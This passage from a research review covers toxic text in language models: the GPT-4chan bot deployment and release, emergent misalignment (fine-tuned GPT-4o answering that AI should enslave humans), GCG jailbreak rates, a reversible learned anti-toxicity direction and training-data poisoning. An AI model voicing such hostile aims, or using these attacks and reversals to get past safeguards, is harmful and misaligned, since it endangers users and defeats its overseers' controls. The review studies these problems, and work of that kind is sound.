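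The alternatives often need more access than DExperts does. CausalDetox requires the model's internal activations, while Shao and colleagues' method and Otter require changing or training its weights. TIDE must replace the prompt's vectors, so it cannot be used through a service that accepts only text, although Saglam and Kalogerias describe it as suitable for black-box models. A developer who can only send and receive text can reject a reply, ask for another or have a second program rewrite it.

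## What can go wrong once a harmful model exists?

A toxic model, once trained, is a file that other people can copy and use for their own purposes. The best-known case is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released in June 2022. Kilcher made it the same way anti-experts are made, by training an existing model further on hostile text, though he did not intend it as one.

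### GPT-4chan

Kilcher started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. He trained it on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages are common. Other researchers had already collected and published the posts. The collection has 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), and over 134 million posts, according to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022). There are more than 800 times as many posts as toxic comments used to train the DExperts anti-expert.

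Kilcher then connected the model to nine bots, which posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were programs. By his own count, they wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. He later adjusted the bots and sent them back, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts over a few days, according to The Gradient (2022).

Many 4chan users took about two days to notice that something was wrong, and they were still accusing each other of being bots days after Kilcher switched his off, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. Two of the clues had little to do with the writing. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable* (2022) explains that the bots posted unusually often and that they all seemed to be in the Seychelles, because Kilcher had disguised their location.

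On June 3, Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also released the trained model, the code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it, but not the code for the bots. He put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a warning that it was very likely to produce hate speech.

Hugging Face first decided to leave the model up. In *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replied that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he thought the model could help researchers study 4chan text, which was already in the training data of some other models. The company had disabled the tool for trying the model in a browser. It then quickly released a feature that restricted access, and soon afterward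 blocked downloads altogether.

In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions. Hugging Face still made the block indefinite because it could not find a license or access control that would limit the model to research. A staff member added that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that the company should have asked him to wait.

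### The objections and Kilcher's defense

Most of the criticism was about the posting and the release. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote in KCramer's discussion that there was nothing wrong with building a 4chan model and testing it. She objected that the bots had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to hateful text without their knowledge or consent, and that anyone could now download the model. Percy Liang, an AI researcher at Stanford, similarly said there were scientifically valuable reasons to train a model on toxic text but that this deployment lacked them. Vee reports that Liang's public statement against the deployment had 360 signatures by early July.

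Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher and writer on AI, was more concerned about scale. He told Vice that if one person could post 30,000 comments in a few days, a coordinated group of 20 or 100 people could do far more harm.

Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that bots and vile language are normal on /pol/, so his posts had not changed anyone's experience. In KCramer's discussion, he asked for a concrete harm from the model's availability that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not also cause. He told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target and therefore unsuitable for organized hate campaigns. But he told The Verge that he would mostly criticize his decision to start the project, because he could have spent the time on something with a better effect on the community.

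Kilcher's critics did not produce the concrete case of harm he asked for, but his experiment was unlikely to reveal one because he had no comparable board without bots and could not follow anonymous readers to see what they did later. He recorded the bots' exchanges with users and offered the records to researchers, who could at least have studied how people replied.

Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that demanding proof of harm misses the point when the harm is so easy to foresee. This is a good argument against releasing the model, since that decision has to be made before anyone can measure the results, but it doesn't show how much harm the model did.

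One critic, KCramer, tried to estimate how much of the output was toxic by giving the model four harmless prompts. Three of them produced unacceptable text, and KCramer concluded that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. With only four trials, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the true share could be under half or close to all.

Kilcher also claimed a research result. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and Fortune (2022) quotes him as saying that it did "significantly better" at giving truthful replies. But The Gradient points out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, because they tended to choose popular misconceptions. A model that answered more randomly would score higher. On the written-answer questions, an irrelevant reply can count as truthful.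 Vee considers exposing this flaw a legitimate contribution to research, though Kilcher could have shown it without releasing the model for download.

### Release and theft

GPT-4chan is strong evidence that a published model is nearly impossible to withdraw. People had downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face later listed a model described as an equal blend of a 4chan version of GPT-J and a second model. That blend had 1,644 downloads in a month. The description suggests that half of the blend is GPT-4chan but doesn't confirm it.

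The evidence of harm from those copies is weak, because a download count doesn't show who got the model or what they did with it. We also can't use the case to estimate how likely theft is, since Kilcher gave the model away. But a stolen copy would work just as well as a published one and would be as hard to get back.

How much danger a stolen copy adds also depends on what people could build without it. The comments that Liu and colleagues used are public, and training their smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes, so a stolen copy would save a competent programmer very little work. Kilcher made a similar argument about GPT-4chan. The Gradient replied that preparing and training such a model is a real obstacle for programmers who know little about AI, and that he had removed it for them.

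The DExperts anti-expert also produces much weaker text than current models. Losing control of the generators behind *BingoGuard* would be more serious, because some of them learned to give practical help with harmful activities.

### Steering in reverse

Liu et al. and Niu et al. both acknowledge that someone could use their steering methods to produce toxic text instead of preventing it. There is good evidence that this is technically possible, since DExperts made text more negative as well as more positive in the sentiment experiments. Neither group reports an actual case of misuse.

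### Harmful behavior beyond the training topic

A model trained on one kind of bad behavior may also behave badly on subjects its training never covered. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment in a paper of the same name. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

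On eight questions selected for the test, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent.

Betley and colleagues used three controls to look for the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it.
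- When the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was equally insecure. The apparent intent behind the code therefore mattered.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them, but it was much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. The effect is therefore different from a simple loss of the habit of refusing.

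Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without code by training open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 6 percent for an open model trained on the insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, at a rate of about 8 percent, so using a small model does not rule it out.

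In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They found a pattern of internal activity that strongly influenced the misaligned answers and called it a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

Several groups have produced emergent misalignment in chat models using different data and models, so the evidence for it is strong. GPT-4chan is not another example. It turned KCramer's prompt about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory, but such theories are common on /pol/, so the model was repeating what it had learned there.

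There is no direct evidence on whether anti-experts like the one in DExperts show the effect that Betley and colleagues described. Liu and colleagues and Niu and colleagues published earlier and tested only ordinary text continuation. Their training data also differed from the data that produced the effect. An insulting reader comment is openly hostile, while the insecure code and the bad advice came from an assistant that was supposed to be helping.

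Even if an anti-expert became misaligned more broadly, users would not read its answers. If training on insults also made the anti-expert more likely than the expert to recommend a dangerous drug dose, DExperts would make that recommendation rarer, so the side effect would make the output safer. But steering might also suppress harmless words, as it can with dialect, so worse writing on unrelated subjects is a more likely problem than hostile answers.

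This protection depends on using the model only for subtraction. If a developer has the model write training data or test cases, any broader misalignment can show up in the text. The experiments are therefore more relevant to generators like those behind *BingoGuard*.

Researchers could test directly, with little effort, whether an anti-expert has changed beyond its training topic and whether any of that change affects the responses users see. They could put the questions from the misalignment experiments to a chat model with and without the anti-expert, and then to the anti-expert alone, if it can answer them.

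### Harm to the people who read and label the text

Substantial evidence shows that reading or viewing disturbing material for a living can harm people. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya, who took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a toxicity detector. The four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

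Those jobs involved far more exposure to harmful text than the rating tasks in steering research. The main human test of DExperts collected 2,880 judgments in total, and most of the texts were probably harmless. Liu and colleagues had ethics board approval and aimed to pay about $7 to $9 an hour. They did not report whether the task distressed anyone, so there is little evidence on whether work on this scale causes distress.

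Labeling the training data took much more reading. If ten people read each of the 160,000 toxic comments, that is 1.6 million readings. Developers can train another anti-expert on the same comments without new labels, but targeting a different kind of abuse may require people to read and label new examples. A few hundred comments can be enough for a useful anti-expert, which would limit how much abuse the labelers have to read.

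Testing a safety filter exposes people to additional harmful text, because someone has to check the biased generator's output. A better generator may make this work more unpleasant, since more of its output is convincing abuse and less is obvious nonsense. Developers can limit how much each person reads, warn people beforehand and let them stop at any time. The steering and filter studies did not compare these measures, so it is unclear how much they help.

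### Which precautions have been tested?

Developers can make a harmful model less dangerous by keeping it small. Small models still work for steering in DExperts, but researchers have not tested how much less harm they could do if misused. A small model can still write short insults, which may be all a spam campaign needs.

Another option is to train an add-on that is useless without its base model, though this offers real protection only if the base model stays private. Niu and colleagues, for example, trained 100 virtual tokens for GPT-2 Large. The tokens take up only about half a megabyte and cannot generate text by themselves, but a thief could easily use them because anyone can download GPT-2 Large. Niu and colleagues proposed the design to save memory, not for security.

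Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan only after more than a thousand downloads. Copies could already spread by then, so the case shows the limits of late restrictions but isn't a fair test of early ones. Oakden-Rayner recommended the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access. Some medical collections also require a course in research ethics. According to The Gradient, researchers who want the *ToxiGen* data must state their purpose on a form. Such rules may deter casual misuse, but they can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

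OpenAI released GPT-2 more gradually in 2019, publishing smaller versions before the full model. According to The Gradient, GPT-2 was not ultimately used to cause harm. That doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model right away.

The surest way to prevent public copies is not to release the model, although insiders or thieves could still leak it. The Gradient lists four studies, including *ToxiGen*, that used models to generate hate speech for research, and none of them released a model trained to write it. Liu and colleagues, however, made their DExperts code and trained models public, including the anti-expert.

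Publishing the models has helped research. Surana and colleagues, for example, used them in their replication. Withholding the anti-expert would have slowed this work but not prevented it, because other researchers could have trained their own from the public comments. For the same reason, withholding it would have done little to stop a determined abuser.

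## Does harmful text in training always make a model worse?

Developers usually try to keep harmful text out of the training data for models that people will use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out explicit material and personal details before training, then doing separate safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several leading developers that mention similar filtering, but none had published exactly what their filters removed or how well they worked.

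The argument for filtering is that a language model learns to predict its training text, so insults in that text become more likely in its output. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective scored 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. Reddit users had shared at least 40,000 of the documents on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on the banned forum WhiteRights.

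Further training on non-toxic text only partly removes a model's toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 88 to 59 percent. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 fell from 33 to 9 percent. They suggested that the model may have memorized toxic text from its original training, or that such text is harder to unlearn.

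That may not be the whole explanation, because filtering from the start does not seem to work much better. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after replacing every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25. For Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 85 to 51 percent, about as much as Gehman and colleagues achieved by training GPT-2 further. The comparison is rough because the models and classifiers differ, but it suggests that much of the remaining toxicity has other sources, such as insults the filter missed and the hostile prompts themselves.

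Filtering out toxic text can also harm a model. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make a model worse at handling their writing. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, another open model with about a billion weights, on filtered web text and posts from /pol/, the 4chan board whose posts Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of web text constant, so the total amount of text grew with the share of 4chan posts, from 20.1 billion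 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

They expected toxic text to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. As a network reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so moving the activations along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

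$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction vector of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

Steering along one direction also moves the activations along any direction that overlaps with it. If a program moves the activations 8 units away from toxicity, and toxicity has an overlap of 0.6 with medicine, the activations also move 4.8 units away from medicine, which could make the model worse at discussing illness. With an overlap of 0.1, they would move only 0.8 units away from medicine.

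Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, but it fell toward the average of the other patterns as the researchers added more examples of the rare ones.

The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each of Olmo's 384 attention heads to distinguish toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the version trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the version with none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes. This shows that toxicity became easier to detect from the activations. The researchers did not measure entanglement in Olmo, and probe accuracy is not a substitute because a probe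 can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with another concept's.

Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained with 4chan text and 6 for the model trained without it. The 4chan list includes "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may represent mentions of a group as well as hostility toward it.

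### Steering by changing activations

To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues mainly used inference-time intervention. Like CausalDetox, it shifts the output of selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes, but it selects the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$h' = h - s\,v$$

where $h$ is a head's output, $v$ is the toxicity direction and $s$ is the strength. The researchers tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they called weak, medium and strong.

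The table compares the version without 4chan text to the one with 10 percent. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training text and steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, unsteered | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
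| No 4chan, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, unsteered | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan text increased to 20 percent. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10 percent and then rose, but it stayed below that of the steered model with no 4chan text.

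The lowest scores, 2.6 and 7.1, came with much worse text prediction. The loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 for the same model without steering. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses, such as medium steering with 10 percent 4chan text (2.85) and strong steering without any (2.88). The version with 4chan text was much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With weaker steering, it did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts, reaching about 20 at a lower loss.

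The benefit may have been larger on ToxiGen because the probes were trained to detect toxicity in ToxiGen statements. If the steering used the probes' directions, it would work best on similar text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely, gives stronger evidence that the benefit extends further. After DPO, the version with 10 percent 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the version with none, and their losses were almost the same. On ToxiGen, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. Ordinary training on example replies showed a benefit of only about two points on each collection.

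The 4chan text did no clear harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, versions trained on equal amounts of text scored 31.2 percent with no 4chan posts, 32.1 percent when the posts made up 10 percent of the text, and 32.8 percent when they made up 20 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the test could not have shown a large drop.

### The test against hostile prompts

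Li and colleagues also tested an attack called GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 AdvBench requests for the version trained with no 4chan text and 82 percent for the version trained with 10 percent 4chan text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46 and 38.5 percent, respectively.

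Steering clearly helped, but the evidence that 4chan text helped further is weak. The 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the version trained with 4chan text more than the version trained without it, and a damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer just because it writes badly.

The experiment also lacks a control for style. Posts on /pol/ are informal and conversational as well as toxic, while C4 contains mostly edited web pages. Training another model on C4 plus harmless forum posts would show how much of the benefit comes from toxicity and how much from more varied language.

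### Penalizing toxic tokens during training

Coalson and colleagues take what looks like the opposite approach. Their method, IF-Guide, tries to stop a model from learning toxic behavior in the first place. It begins by estimating how much each token in the training text contributes to that behavior:

$$S_j = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log P(x_j)$$

The last term describes how the model's weights would change to make training token $x_j$ more probable. The two $g$ terms describe the changes that would make examples of toxic and harmless continuations more probable. $H$ adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to each change. A token gets a high score if learning to predict it would also make toxic continuations more likely. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ prevents words such as "the" from scoring highly just because they appear everywhere.

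The program then selects up to 2 percent of the training tokens, including the immediate neighbors of high-scoring ones, and trains the model to minimize

$$-\sum_{j \notin T}\log P(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T}\log P(x_j)$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda$ is 1. The first sum is the usual training loss, which makes the ordinary tokens more probable, and the second makes the selected tokens less probable.

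The table shows the results for Pythia-1B on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scored the output for toxicity, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen scored it for implicit toxicity. RAD, the reward-model method, has no perplexity score because it rules out some tokens completely.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Implicit toxicity probability | Perplexity |
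|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.591 | 0.563 | 18.7 |
| Filtering by word list | 0.448 | 0.455 | 18.5 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.357 | 0.410 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.433 | 0.406 | 19.1 |
| RAD | 0.138 | 0.278 | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide did best on both toxicity measures, though its advantage was smaller on implicit toxicity, and it had the worst perplexity. Part of its lead on the first measure may be because Detoxify was used both to choose the sample continuations and to score the results.

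These results do not show that a model should never see toxic text. IF-Guide uses toxic text as examples of what to avoid. This is similar to how DExperts uses an anti-expert, but the subtraction happens during training. Removing the training examples that an earlier version of the scoring method ranked highest worked poorly. Removing up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent, and removing half reduced it by a third but made the model much less fluent.

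The penalty also worked on models that had already finished ordinary training. It cut their toxicity probability to between a quarter and an eighth of its former level and raised perplexity by at most 0.5 percent. A model trained on toxic text can therefore still become much less toxic later. Training only on clean text, as Gehman and colleagues did, leaves out the negative examples.

### Do the penalized models lack a toxic direction?

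Coalson and colleagues write that models trained with IF-Guide lack the toxic directions found in other models. In one test that supports this, they collected 426 prompts after which the ordinary Pythia-1B predicted a toxic word, then converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In the ordinary model, toxic words became likely from about layer 10 and reached an average probability of 0.16. In the IF-Guide model, the average never rose above 0.004.

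Another test by Coalson and colleagues contradicts the claim. They took the difference between the model's average activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts and added multiples of it to the final layer. Shifting the IF-Guide model's activations one way had no effect, but shifting them the other way raised the toxicity probability to 1.0, so every prompt drew toxic text. They conclude that the model learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Anyone with access to the activations could reverse it.

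This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Both models learned to distinguish toxic from harmless text, and both can use the distinction to avoid toxicity. A program steers Li and colleagues' model away from toxicity as it writes, while training builds the steering into the IF-Guide model's weights.

IF-Guide also made a model harder to attack. GCG attacks produced toxic text about 40 percent of the time on both an ordinary 410-million-weight model and one trained with DPO, but only 22 percent of the time on one trained with IF-Guide. With 100 prompts, that difference is unlikely to be chance. The attacks were designed to draw out toxic sentences, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would resist requests for dangerous instructions.

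### Keeping harmful subjects but changing how they appear

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found in *Safety Pretraining* that filtering alone can backfire. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. They then gave each model the same safety training, followed by training on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals even though it contains nothing harmful. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this training.

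| Text used in the original training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Also unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Also examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Also lessons explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |

The researchers think the model trained only on the safest text did worse because it had never learned to recognize harm. The five-point difference is small enough that only repeated training runs could confirm it. The larger improvements came from text that discusses harmful subjects without endorsing them. In one example, a program turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.

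Adding warning markers reduced the success rate to about 8 percent. The program inserts a special token at random places in unsafe passages, so the model learns to predict the token when text is becoming harmful. While the model writes, the program can check how likely the marker is after each possible continuation and discard the half where it is most likely. Other methods use a separate toxic model for this warning. Teaching the marker only during later training left the success rate at about 30 percent.

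Timing may matter for the other measures too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that adding safety data at the start, or after the first fifth of training, gave better protection in ordinary use than adding it later.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better when O'Brien and colleagues used it to remove specialized knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the original training documents. Another version used a trained classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the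 computation needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing them the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

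The knowledge was also hard to restore. Fine-tuning can undo many other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training.

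When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. Adding the other safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

### Why tone and knowledge may behave differently

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the results differ because toxicity is a tendency, while weapons knowledge is a set of facts. In their view, a model can insult someone by combining common words with a hostile tone, and it can learn both from such a wide range of text that removing the worst examples leaves most of it in place. But a model is unlikely to work out a specific laboratory procedure that its training text never described.

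Some of their own evidence supports it. When they tested the *Safety Pretraining* models, a filtered version was not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one. Similarly, in *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained with no known unsafe images still produced some unsafe ones, apparently by combining safe elements. Further training on only safe images made the problem worse, whereas training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

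The hypothesis still needs a direct test. The studies used different model sizes, filters and attacks, so the kind of harmful text is only one possible explanation for their results. A better experiment would remove insults from one model's training text and weapons knowledge from another's, keep everything else the same, and run the same attacks on both.

Many cases fall between the two categories. Instructions for manipulating someone and conspiracy theories, for example, involve both knowledge and tone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly separates filtering for dangerous abilities from filtering to influence a model's character. It favors filtering for dangerous abilities because safeguards added later are still unreliable, but notes that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter.

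The effect also depends on what developers do after adding the harmful text. Li and colleagues' model with 10 percent 4chan text in its training data was clearly more toxic than their model with none, and became the less toxic of the two only after a further step such as steering or DPO. Even a written instruction to be respectful was enough. With that instruction, the 4chan version scored 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.0 for the other. Adding toxic text is riskier for an open model than for one a company runs itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the instruction or the steering.

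### What a model with a billion weights cannot show

Developers cannot use Li and colleagues' results to decide how much toxic text to put in a current model. Li and colleagues describe 10 percent as the best share for their own small models and recommend finding the figure by experiment. Ten percent is more than twice the toxic share that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's training text, so the result does not by itself justify leaving web text unfiltered.

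The total amount of toxic text may matter, rather than its share of the training text. Ten percent of Olmo's training text was about 2 billion tokens. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and filtering left only 0.1 percent of them toxic, the training text would still contain 10 billion toxic tokens. Large models may therefore already have enough examples for a clear toxicity direction if it depends on the total number, but filtering could still leave them with too few if it depends on the share.

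Larger networks also have more room for separate concepts. Li and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible value of the highest entanglement among $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

In their tiny network, with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. With the 1,024 dimensions they list for Olmo, it is never more than about 0.03. Real networks can have far more overlap than the minimum, but the tiny network had much less room to keep concepts apart. Steering might therefore do less damage in a large model even without extra toxic text.

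Even among small models, some other effects of training data change with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted comments that favored one of two competing names. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent. Although this bias was a preference between names and not toxicity, the result is a reason not to assume that 4chan text would have the same effect on a larger model.

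IF-Guide also made models worse at predicting text. When Coalson and colleagues used it from the start of training, perplexity rose by about 4 percent for a model with 160 million weights and by 19 percent for Pythia-1B. They attribute this to the small amount of training text, one billion tokens, and expect the method to work better with more, but they did not test that.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2026 4chan experiment, at the original model size or larger. Repeating it at the original size would take fairly little computing, because each version trained in less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. Adding a version with harmless forum posts would help explain the result, but only larger models can show whether the result still holds for the systems people use now.
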